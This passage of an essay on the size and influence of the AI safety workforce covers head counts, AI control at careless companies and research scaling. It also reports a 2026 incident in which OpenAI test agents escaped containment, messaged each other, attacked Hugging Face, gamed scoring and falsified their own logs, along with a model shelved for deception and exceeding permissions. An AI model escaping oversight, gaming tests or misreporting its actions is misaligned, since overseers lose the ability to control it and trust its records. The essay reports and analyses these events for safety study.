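The competing estimate of "a few hundred people" came from a commenter who, judging by another reader's response, was Christiano himself. He counted work on current models. He also suggested that studying deliberately misaligned models might be the best way to work on alignment at present, so it would be odd to say that the people who do it are working on something else. If the commenter was Christiano, he rejected the strict test even though his own research programme passes it, which makes his objection harder to dismiss as self-interest.

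Other readers thought the list applied its own criteria inconsistently. One asked why it included the Alignment Research Center's ambitious attempt to understand models from the inside but not interpretability research on today's models. Another objected to including Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge which is right. This reader argued that debate has much the same weaknesses as the methods the post leaves out, because it produces a training signal and will not work for systems of unlimited ability. Readers also named people the list had missed, including MIRI's small research team and groups inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

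The disagreement is about whether methods that work on today's models will also work on much smarter ones. One reader argued that researchers who want to align current systems will naturally choose methods that depend on the system being weak, because those methods are easier and give quick results. On this view, several hundred people could make steady progress on current models without getting much closer to aligning much smarter ones, which is the post's concern.

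Christiano's side replies that today's methods may only need to work on systems slightly smarter than people, which could then help to align their successors. Another commenter similarly distinguished aligning AI of any ability from aligning the earliest superintelligent systems, which might be much easier. Nobody can yet test which side is right, so both counts are useful. "A few hundred" is a fair estimate of how many people are trying to make AI systems do what people intend. The smaller number is closer to how many have a method designed to keep working however capable the systems become.

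### AI security

Counts of AI security staff are even less complete. McAleese labels five organisations in his technical list "AI security": Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI, Gray Swan AI and Palisade Research. Together they have 21 FTEs. This figure leaves out the security departments of the companies that hold the model weights, so it is not an estimate of how many people protect frontier AI from theft and attack.

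Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* (2026), gives a better figure. Chaver works at the funder Coefficient Giving and looked for people working on five problems that seemed both important and short of staff:

- keeping model weights and algorithms from being stolen or tampered with;
- controlling who can use a powerful model, and for what;
- verifying what large computing centres are being used for;
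- using AI systems as workers without having to trust them;
- preventing and detecting rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs without permission.

About 120 people had done significant work on these problems with extreme risks in mind. Chaver estimated that their work amounted to only 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, so on average each person spent a third to a half of their time on it.

The people are spread unevenly. Chaver estimates that 30 to 40 work on protecting model weights from theft, but only 1 to 5 work on monitoring a company's own network and computers for rogue deployments and planning how to respond. OpenAI needed something close to this monitoring and response work when its agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Chaver finds another 150 to 200 people protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, work that already has mainstream attention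 and funding. Including them would more than double the figure for AI security, but they protect the rest of the world from AI rather than protecting AI systems.

Chaver calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and says it probably missed independent and non-public research. Missing the non-public research matters more, because security teams rarely publish what they do. Chaver also describes a security job at a frontier company as the most direct way to work on these problems. An engineer who runs ordinary access controls there might do more to stop the theft of model weights than a researcher who writes about it, and still not be counted in any of these figures.

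The SL5 Task Force, a project to protect frontier AI development from attackers as capable as hostile states, has more than 50 participants, according to its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. They include decision-makers at AI companies, national security officials, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. They are contributing to a plan, and most presumably have other jobs. Chaver already includes the project among the efforts to improve security, so adding its participants to the 120 would count some people twice. Glass.ai's 373 overlaps with both figures because its definition of safety staff includes people who keep AI systems secure.

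### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted a curve to his data for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical FTEs had grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, that number doubles about every 3.6 years. The number of technical organisations grew slightly faster, by 24% a year.

The true growth rate for staff is probably higher. McAleese assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in his data in 2010. This overstates staff numbers in the early years and so understates growth. One commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. His 2022 model, which assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from zero, gave a growth rate of 28% a year, a doubling time of 2.8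 years.

McAleese's head counts rose from 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or about 26% a year, although some of that growth comes from a longer list. 80,000 Hours writes that the field grew by 3,000% in eight years, from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, which is more than 50% a year. But its starting and final figures come from different people, and the final one includes non-technical staff, whom McAleese had begun to count more broadly. For technical staff at dedicated organisations, 20 to 30% a year seems the safest estimate.

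One reader thought the curve was already levelling off in 2025. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September, before the last of that year's organisations had appeared. If his trends have continued since then, the dedicated organisations would have about 1,450 FTEs by December 2026. Nobody appears to have published a newer list to check this projection against.

### Safety researchers and capabilities researchers

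Whether growth of 20 to 30% is fast depends on how quickly capabilities research is growing. A reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees to 3,000 in four years and a rough doubling of machine-learning papers every two years. OpenAI's headcount is a poor guide to research growth because it includes sales and support staff. The number of accepted conference papers is a better guide, and it rose by about 29% a year between 2019 and 2025, slightly below the reader's estimate.

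Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives figures of 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 people in capabilities research, a ratio of about 1 to 330. McAleese's figure of 604 technical safety FTEs is about double the 300, but the ratio would have hardly changed if capabilities research grew by 30 to 40% a year. At that rate, the 100,000 people in March 2023 would have become roughly 190,000 to 230,000 by September 2025, or between 320 and 380 for each technical safety FTE.

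Other data give very different ratios. Glass.ai's count gives one safety employee for about every 28 others at four frontier companies, and the 2026 conference papers include one safety paper for every 11 others. The ratios differ mainly because they define the non-safety group differently. Aschenbrenner's 100,000 was a guess at the number of people worldwide doing capabilities research, most of whom will never work on a frontier model. McAleese has said he would put the number far lower because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

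The company ratio is the most relevant to the danger from frontier AI, because these companies build it. It probably understates the share of researchers who work on safety, because the 11,000 include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. However, Glass.ai's generous definition of safety raises the ratio. Even if half of the 11,000 had nothing to do with building AI, safety staff would be only about 7% of the rest.

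### What each number measures

The figures below overlap, so adding them together would count many people more than once.

| Figure | What it measures | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 400 FTEs (Hilton) | People working directly on existential risk from AI | January 2023 | 90% interval runs from 200 to 1,000 |
| 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs (McAleese) | Staff at organisations identified with AI safety | September 2025, later corrected | Misses many academics, Chinese groups and company staff |
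| "A few thousand people" (Qureshi) | Everyone focused on the most important AI risks | 2026 | No published method |
| 373 people, about 3.4% of staff (Glass.ai, in Mint) | Safety and security staff at four frontier companies | March 2026 | Relies on public profiles; three of the companies say it is too low |
| 8.3% of accepted papers | Safety's share of research at two leading conferences | 2026 | Counts papers, and a language model judged which were about safety |
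| "Almost nobody" or "a few hundred people" (*PSA* and a reply) | People working directly on alignment | June 2026 | Depends on whether work on current models counts |
| 21 FTEs (McAleese) | Staff at five organisations labelled "AI security" | September 2025 | Leaves out the frontier companies' security departments |
| About 120 people, or 40 to 60 FTEs (Chaver) | People working on five neglected AI security problems | January 2026 | Misses non-public work |
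| 1 to 330 (*Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*) | Alignment researchers compared with capabilities researchers | March 2023 | The larger number is a guess |

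## Can safety staff stop or correct a dangerous AI system?

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, argues in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that ten worried employees could substantially reduce the danger from a careless AI company. He thought too many AI safety plans assumed a responsible company with a long lead over its rivals, and he wanted researchers to prepare for something worse. Ten people would be a small group compared with Anthropic's current safety staff, which has about 40 researchers by the lower of the two published counts.

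### Ten people at a careless company

Shlegeris thinks a very cautious company would want less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than a 5% chance even if the systems were trying hard to get around its safeguards. He doubts that competition will allow many companies to meet that standard. A reasonable company in a great hurry would accept much more risk. The ten people he describes work at an even less careful company, which mentions AI risk from time to time but is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.

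The ten staff could gather evidence of danger to win over their colleagues, do alignment research, or install safeguards. Shlegeris focuses on safeguards. He assumes that the company, like many start-ups, lets staff work on projects they start themselves. But the ten have little political capital, so they can continue only if leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them.

Their safeguards must therefore use little computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's total. The safeguards must also make almost no work for anyone else, because the company will drop whatever slows another team down. They can be complicated if the ten handle the complexity themselves. For example, the ten might build an elaborate system to review what the company's AI agents have done, as long as the engineers who use the agents can work as before.

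Shlegeris expects far more worried people to be outside the company than inside it, and he wants the outsiders to develop methods that the ten insiders can use. He suggests that if one careless company is well ahead, its more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize safeguards the leader could adopt over making their own, weaker systems safer. His argument implies that the field needs a few capable people at every major developer and many more elsewhere to supply them with methods.

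### What the commenters doubted

The most persistent critic, a commenter the others call Rohin, drew on experience at Google. Rohin's main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone's work harder. Companies' systems are complicated, and even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter agreed, adding that busy engineers leave a system alone once it just about works, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer them a benefit that offsets the risk of breaking it.

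Shlegeris replied that Rohin was relying too much on the example of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. The ten would mostly deal with AI systems that the company uses internally, where there are fewer customers and products to disrupt. Rohin had already made one exception of this kind, saying that reviewing the actions of internal AI systems afterwards would make some people's work harder, "but probably not a ton". This concession is important because such monitoring is among the most useful things the ten could do.

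They also disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. At a company with 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1%. Shlegeris estimated 3%, after being persuaded by a commenter who argued that some of the ten's work would be so obviously sensible that they could get more than their share. Rohin thought they would get less, perhaps 0.3%, because safety work needs less computing power than building models and the company would value it less. Neither figure is based on data. The tenfold difference may not matter much, since Rohin thought a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

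Rohin's last, stronger objection was that a well-chosen group of ten might achieve something, but Shlegeris had given no reason to expect that the ten would be well chosen, and ten average safety researchers would probably achieve little. Shlegeris largely agreed. He wrote that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which he considers unusual among people in AI safety. The claim that ten people are enough therefore depends on some of them having a talent for office politics, which the field does not select for. A larger field would contain more people with that talent, but training more researchers of the usual kind might not put any of those people in the right jobs.

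Other commenters worried about how the company might respond. It might stop hiring people who care about misalignment, having learned that they cause trouble. It might give its most important project to a tiny trusted group, leaving the ten with nothing to monitor. Or it might keep its teams apart, so that the ten never hear about the riskiest work. Rohin thought this last problem could arise without ill will, because information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless somebody works hard to share it.

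### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety test results. The company had planned to release Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal testing Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

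OpenAI made this commercially costly decision a day before its annual developer conference. Customers would have noticed at least one improvement over the previous model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Similarly, some former employees told the columnist Parmy Olson for her article in Mint that they had rarely seen safety concerns hold a model back.

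How much power the safety staff had is less clear. Jain explained the decision in public, but that does not show who made it, or whether Jain's team would have prevailed over a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. The decision also made some commercial sense, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The delay was also short. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to *AI #195*, a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

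Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. But a company can lose control of a model it never releases. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July was an internal prototype, so tests before release would not have stopped the attack.

Some employees have influence without being able to block anything. Olson reports that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", the 84 pages of moral guidelines for its Claude models. Whoever writes such a document affects how a model behaves in a vast number of conversations. This supports Shlegeris's view that a few well-placed people can matter a great deal. But the guidelines help only if the model follows them, and getting a model to do so reliably is an unsolved problem.

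### Promises that did not last

OpenAI's Superalignment team had far better conditions than Shlegeris's ten people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, were two of the company's best-known researchers, and when OpenAI set up the team in 2023, it publicly promised 20% of its computing power for the work. Olson recounts that within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left.

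The promise was also smaller than it sounded. According to one of Shlegeris's commenters, OpenAI had offered 20% of the computing power it had obtained so far, spread over four years. A frontier company's computing power grows quickly, so a fixed amount soon becomes a small part of the total. The commenter thought that 3% of a company's total computing power, the share Shlegeris gives his ten people, would probably be more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment and then taken back. A company that does not care about safety seems unlikely to give its safety staff that much.

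In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development under certain conditions whatever its rivals did. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gives this decision as one of its reasons for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

A respectable argument for the change is that if a relatively careful company stops while the others carry on, the careless ones take the lead. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic has suggested a system in which governments and developers could jointly agree when to slow down. But Anthropic's safety staff can no longer point to a written commitment when they think a model is too dangerous. They have to persuade the leadership that pausing is wise,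 probably when a rival is about to release something better.

### Researchers who left

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned the same month. He wrote in a farewell note, which Olson quotes, that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The passages she quotes describe constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but they don't mention any particular decision that he tried to change. They are good evidence of how the job felt to someone senior, but weaker evidence about whether Anthropic ignored a warning.

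Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in the summer of 2026 over military contracts. NDTV Profit reports that he said Google had broken its ethical commitments by letting the Pentagon use its technology with no binding ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Google replied that keeping users safe remained its top priority. In 2018, DeepMind and some of its leaders had pledged not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Turner describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) how such promises failed under pressure.

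Turner had tried to change the outcome from inside Google. In a shorter version of the essay, he writes that many people hope someone powerful will say no when things get bad enough, and that he tested this hope for months. An internal proposal was neglected until Google signed the deal. His case shows a safety researcher failing to hold his employer to a written pledge. But his complaint was not about losing control of AI, so the case does not show that Google would ignore evidence that a model was dangerous. Turner adds that Anthropic defended its own limits on military use, so a company's staff do not always lose such arguments.

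Shlegeris says that whether safety staff like Sharma and Turner should stay depends on their skills and on the company. He usually advises against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. He doesn't extend that advice to Anthropic, where so many people would try to put sensible safeguards in place that one more makes less difference. He also says that most of the people he has talked to left mainly because they disliked working at their company and thought their research would go better elsewhere, rather than in protest.

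Rishub Jain (not the Jain at OpenAI) left Google DeepMind in May 2026 for better conditions. He had studied how people and AI systems could check models together, until modest results discouraged some of his colleagues and he left the safety team. He continued the research in his own time and paid for some of the computing power himself. After he left the company, he and a co-founder raised $6.5 million for a non-profit to do the same research, and NDTV Profit reports that he expects to have more resources there than he had at Google. But he no longer works at a company that decides how to train and release a frontier model, and Shlegeris's argument depends on having people at such companies.

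### Does the staff petition show influence?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI down (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers included company leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, although some reports describe the signers as researchers.

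More than 1000 AI researchers signed a call for the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried that AI systems would soon do most of the work of improving AI, and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signers wanted the ability to slow down later if necessary, and were not calling for a pause.

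The letter does show that employees can influence opinion inside the companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the same day that the industry might have to pace its progress. In September, Altman and Amodei called for slower development.

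But the signatories probably would not have needed to petition a government if they could slow AI development themselves. Amodei runs one of the leading companies and could reduce its pace, up to a point. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started another AI company, Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily before the government became involved. The letter suggests that safety staff have won much of the argument about whether AI might need to slow down, but cannot slow it because the pace depends on competition between their employers.

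Signing was also fairly safe for most of the signers, since some of their bosses had signed too. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* described the petition as a gesture the signers must have known was futile, given how hostile the government was to international cooperation. The White House did reach an agreement with the leading companies two months later, but it covers controls and audits and provides no way to slow anyone down.

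### The attack on Hugging Face

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had the kind of monitoring that Shlegeris's ten people would want. An automated system read the reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote as they worked and looked for signs of trouble. It covered most of the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff used, and many training runs. But OpenAI later admitted that the system did not cover the tests of hacking ability in which agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

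OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. The table follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed examples of both |
| 27 June | Explored OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
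| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Staff found a serious compromise, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not know |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement and contacted it as a customer |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research network | Received an alert, found the connection and told the public |

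OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it ended, but the incident as a whole took longer to recognise. One team saw some of the agents' activity in May and others investigated part of it in June, yet for nearly two months nobody connected the evidence. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* is therefore slightly too harsh in saying that the agents hacked through several systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing.

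The 27 June entry is the most troubling. The on-call staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using an internal service to pass messages. By OpenAI's account, they then advised that the test could go on. Giving safety staff a veto would not have helped if they saw no reason to use it. The leaders who handled the next alert, eight days later, did not know that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. Rohin had described much the same problem, in which information at a large, fast-moving company did not reach the people who needed it.

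Within five days of understanding what had happened, OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the model mainly responsible. It also paused one kind of training for its newest models and moved staff to safety and security work. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. So a frontier company can stop a dangerous system and accept serious setbacks, at least after a public embarrassment.

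OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a test or training run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed to establish that the alert was false to let the test continue, but only if the alert had counted as one of the most severe.

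OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This suggests that a fairly cheap safeguard of the kind Shlegeris recommends could have prevented the worst of the incident. But OpenAI improved the monitoring by studying this incident, so a fair test would need agents that misbehave in a new way.

### What the outside investigators found

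Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents had little need to steal answers because they had already worked out how to produce them. They mainly tried to learn how the test was scored so they could make their cheating look legitimate. They were also wrong about the scoring, since OpenAI was not making the check they expected.

Many agents recognised that the attack was unrelated to the task OpenAI had set them but joined in anyway, while a few refused. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions. These experiments were small, but they matter for efforts to keep AI systems safe through monitoring, which depends on accurate records. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view that the incident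 was a major warning shot and might be the last.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards, its response or the full extent of the damage, and they concentrated on a single week. They could not run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI did invite them back twice after they raised problems with the data. It also provided computing credits worth about $400,000, but METR took no payment.

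The three investigators admit in a footnote that they knew a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that they hid anything important. But investigators have a reason to be gentle with a company if their next investigation depends on its goodwill.

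A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report blamed OpenAI rather than METR for this, and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR has asked for something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases, from several companies, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

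The three investigators also relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long records. Wijk told the Indian Express that these systems were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of five companies and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Leaders of some other large technology companies, including Microsoft, attended but did not sign.

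The Accord is one page long and sets out four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any faults;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

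This would fill some of the gaps that became clear over the summer. An internal team assigned to check OpenAI's monitoring might have noticed that it did not cover the hacking tests. An outside auditor would assess a company's safeguards, which METR's investigators had agreed not to do, and would do so before something went wrong. The fourth layer may change less at OpenAI, because the company already had a senior Safety and Security Committee while the agents were uncontained. OpenAI's first statement on the attack (2026) mentions that this committee was overseeing the company's review.

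Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

All of this remains voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, or give a good one too little access. The signatories have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, and the text allows for turning these into law later.

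The Accord also does not settle whether companies must tell anyone when they lose control of a system. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained after the July incident that reporting such events was still voluntary. He has backed two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Under the Accord alone, an auditor who found a dangerous model could report it to a committee of the company's board, and the company would decide whether to turn it off.

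## Does a larger field produce proportionally more progress?

Hiring more researchers might produce better alignment methods and catch more faults before release, though it would not give an auditor the power to switch off a dangerous model. It is less obvious that ten times as many people would make ten times as much progress. Studies of science and economic growth suggest that researchers duplicate each other's work as a field grows, that a minority of them produce most of the results, and that small teams may have more original ideas. If all of that is right, a few hundred good people might do nearly as well as a few thousand.

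### Duplicated effort

Growth economists describe research with an equation that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones showed that the record of industrialised countries did not fit. With L for the number of researchers, the version in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) is:

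growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of knowledge or technology, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is below 1, the gain is smaller.

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) calls the loss from duplicated research the "stepping on toes" effect. Two researchers may independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or two companies may knowingly race for the same patent. Safety researchers have less reason to race for patents, but two groups can easily build the same test or find the same flaw in a monitoring method.

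In a field ten times its present size, progress would be 10^λ times as fast:

| λ | Speed of progress | What one more researcher would add, compared with today | Time to finish a task that now takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | The same | 2 years |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 56% | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 6.3 years |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 16% | 12.6 years |

The times are calculated for a field that stays the same size throughout. In that case, β doesn't affect the comparison, because the small and large fields have to work through the same increasingly difficult ideas.

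Even at the lowest value in the table, the larger field finishes more than seven years sooner. Duplication makes each extra researcher less valuable, but it doesn't make a small field better than a large one. Someone who thinks that a catastrophe is likely, and that research could prevent it, might willingly spend ten times as much to make progress 1.6 times as fast.

### What is the value of λ?

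Published estimates of λ run from about 0.2 to more than 2. Jones and Williams calculated a lower bound of about 0.5 from three figures for the American economy. They assumed that research spending returns at least 30% a year and makes up at least 2.2% of output, and that productivity grows by 1.25% a year. They multiplied the first two figures and divided by the third. They knew of one much lower estimate, about 0.2, but doubted it because it relied on patent counts, which change oddly over time.

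That low figure has more support than they acknowledged. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. Its average estimate was also about 0.2, although studies that measured labour tended to give higher values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 as a conservative value, which means that 100 times the effort would make research about 30 times as fast.

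Erdil and colleagues made their own estimates, but the limited data left them very uncertain. For American productivity between 1948 and 2014, they got 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out that extra researchers made no difference. The number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen almost perfectly together, which made the 67 annual figures about as informative as 3. For four areas of software, their central estimates were between 1.3 and 2.1, but the 90% interval for one of them, computer vision, ran from 0.3 to 6.

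Their most precise result, 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, is for Stockfish, a free chess program. Chess programs have ratings, so anyone can see how much each new version has improved. But the input was the number of tests the project ran each day, not the number of people working on it.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate for AI safety, and it would be hard to make one. Alignment has no equivalent of a chess rating, and nobody can observe the output that matters most, a lower chance of catastrophe. The input is nearly as hard to measure. Safety papers at the leading conferences, for example, have multiplied much faster than staff at dedicated safety organisations, so an economist who measured effort by papers would get a much lower λ for the same progress than one who measured it by staff.

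Some of the apparent duplication may instead reflect a fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that this average fell as the research workforce expanded, because the most able people had tended to choose research already. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Ekerdt and Wu attribute around half of the "stepping on toes" effect to this fall.

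Which explanation is right matters because better coordination can reduce duplication but can't make newcomers more able. Falling ability may be less of a problem for AI safety than for research as a whole, since the field is tiny compared with the number of engineers and scientists it could recruit. Aschenbrenner complained in 2023 that the best machine-learning researchers were working on other things.

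A λ between 0.5 and 0.75 seems a reasonable working assumption, but that range comes from data on whole economies, and a value of 0.2 is possible.

### Do a few people produce most of the results?

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how often each name appeared in a ten-year index of chemistry papers. He concluded that the number of authors who write n papers is about 1/n² of the number who write one. By this rule, now called Lotka's law, about 60% of authors write a single paper, 15% write two, 7% write three, and about 6% write more than ten.

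Price's law is a more extreme version of Lotka's law. It states that half of all papers come from a group of authors whose size is the square root of the total number. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) explains that it can be derived from Lotka's law. If Price's law held for the roughly 600 technical staff at safety organisations, about 25 of them (the square root of 600) would produce half the output.

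The evidence for so much concentration is weaker than the word "law" suggests. According to *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016), Lotka fitted a straight line to his data on a logarithmic graph, a method that later statisticians found unreliable. The 2015 review calls his distribution too simple, because people's productivity varies over time and between subjects.

AI research looks less concentrated. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) found that the number of AI authors with n papers fell in proportion to 1/n^2.84, much faster than the 1/n^2 of Lotka's law. Very prolific authors were therefore rarer, and only about 0.6% wrote more than ten papers. On those figures, the top 25 of 600 authors would write a little under a quarter of the papers, and the top 160 or so would write half.

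These are all counts of papers, and the value of research may be far more unequal. One method that reliably aligned advanced AI would be worth more than thousands of minor papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the possibility that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius. If so, finding one exceptional researcher might achieve far more than adding many ordinary ones.

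Price's law describes how a field's output is divided among its authors, so it doesn't show that total output grows only with the square root of the field's size. Even if the best 25 people produce half of a field's output, removing everyone else could reduce output by more than half, because the best people often rely on colleagues who run their experiments and find their mistakes.

### Searching for the best people

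The case for a small elite also depends on somebody being able to pick the elite in advance. If nobody can, unequal talent is a reason for a larger field, because a wider search is likely to find better people.

The size of the gain depends on how unequal researchers are in ability. Suppose that research ability follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, which means that each time the standard doubles, only a quarter as many people meet it. The best of n people will then be somewhere near the level that one person in n exceeds, which rises with the square root of n. Among 600 people, the best would on average be about 43 times as productive as the least productive. Among 6,000, the best would be about 137 times as productive as the least productive, or 3.2 times as productive as the best of the 600, and the other 5,999 would contribute too.

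If ability followed a bell curve instead, the same expansion would raise the best researcher's expected ability only from about 3.1 to 3.7 standard deviations above the average. So people who believe most strongly in rare genius have the most reason to want a wide search.

This calculation assumes that newcomers are as good on average as the people already in the field. If the most talented people joined first, as Ekerdt and Wu found for research in general, searching more widely would help less. The field also has to recognise exceptional newcomers and give them useful work, which is difficult when there are too few senior researchers to supervise them.

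The same reasoning applies to ideas. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) models organisations that test many ideas and keep the ones that work. In the programme it analyses, larger tests soon stopped helping much, but the returns from testing more ideas diminished slowly. Extra ideas would eventually add nothing, but the programme was far from that point. Safety researchers can't fully copy this method, because a test on today's models may not show whether an idea would work on a much more capable one.

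### Are small teams more original?

The best-known evidence for small groups is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a 2019 *Nature* paper by Wu, Wang and Evans. It analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014.

The disruption score measures whether a piece of work displaced what came before it or built on it. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its sources, and as developmental if they cite it together with those sources. The score is the difference between the number of later papers that cite only the new paper and the number that cite both it and its sources, divided by the total number that cite either or both. It runs from −1 for purely developmental work to +1 for purely disruptive work.

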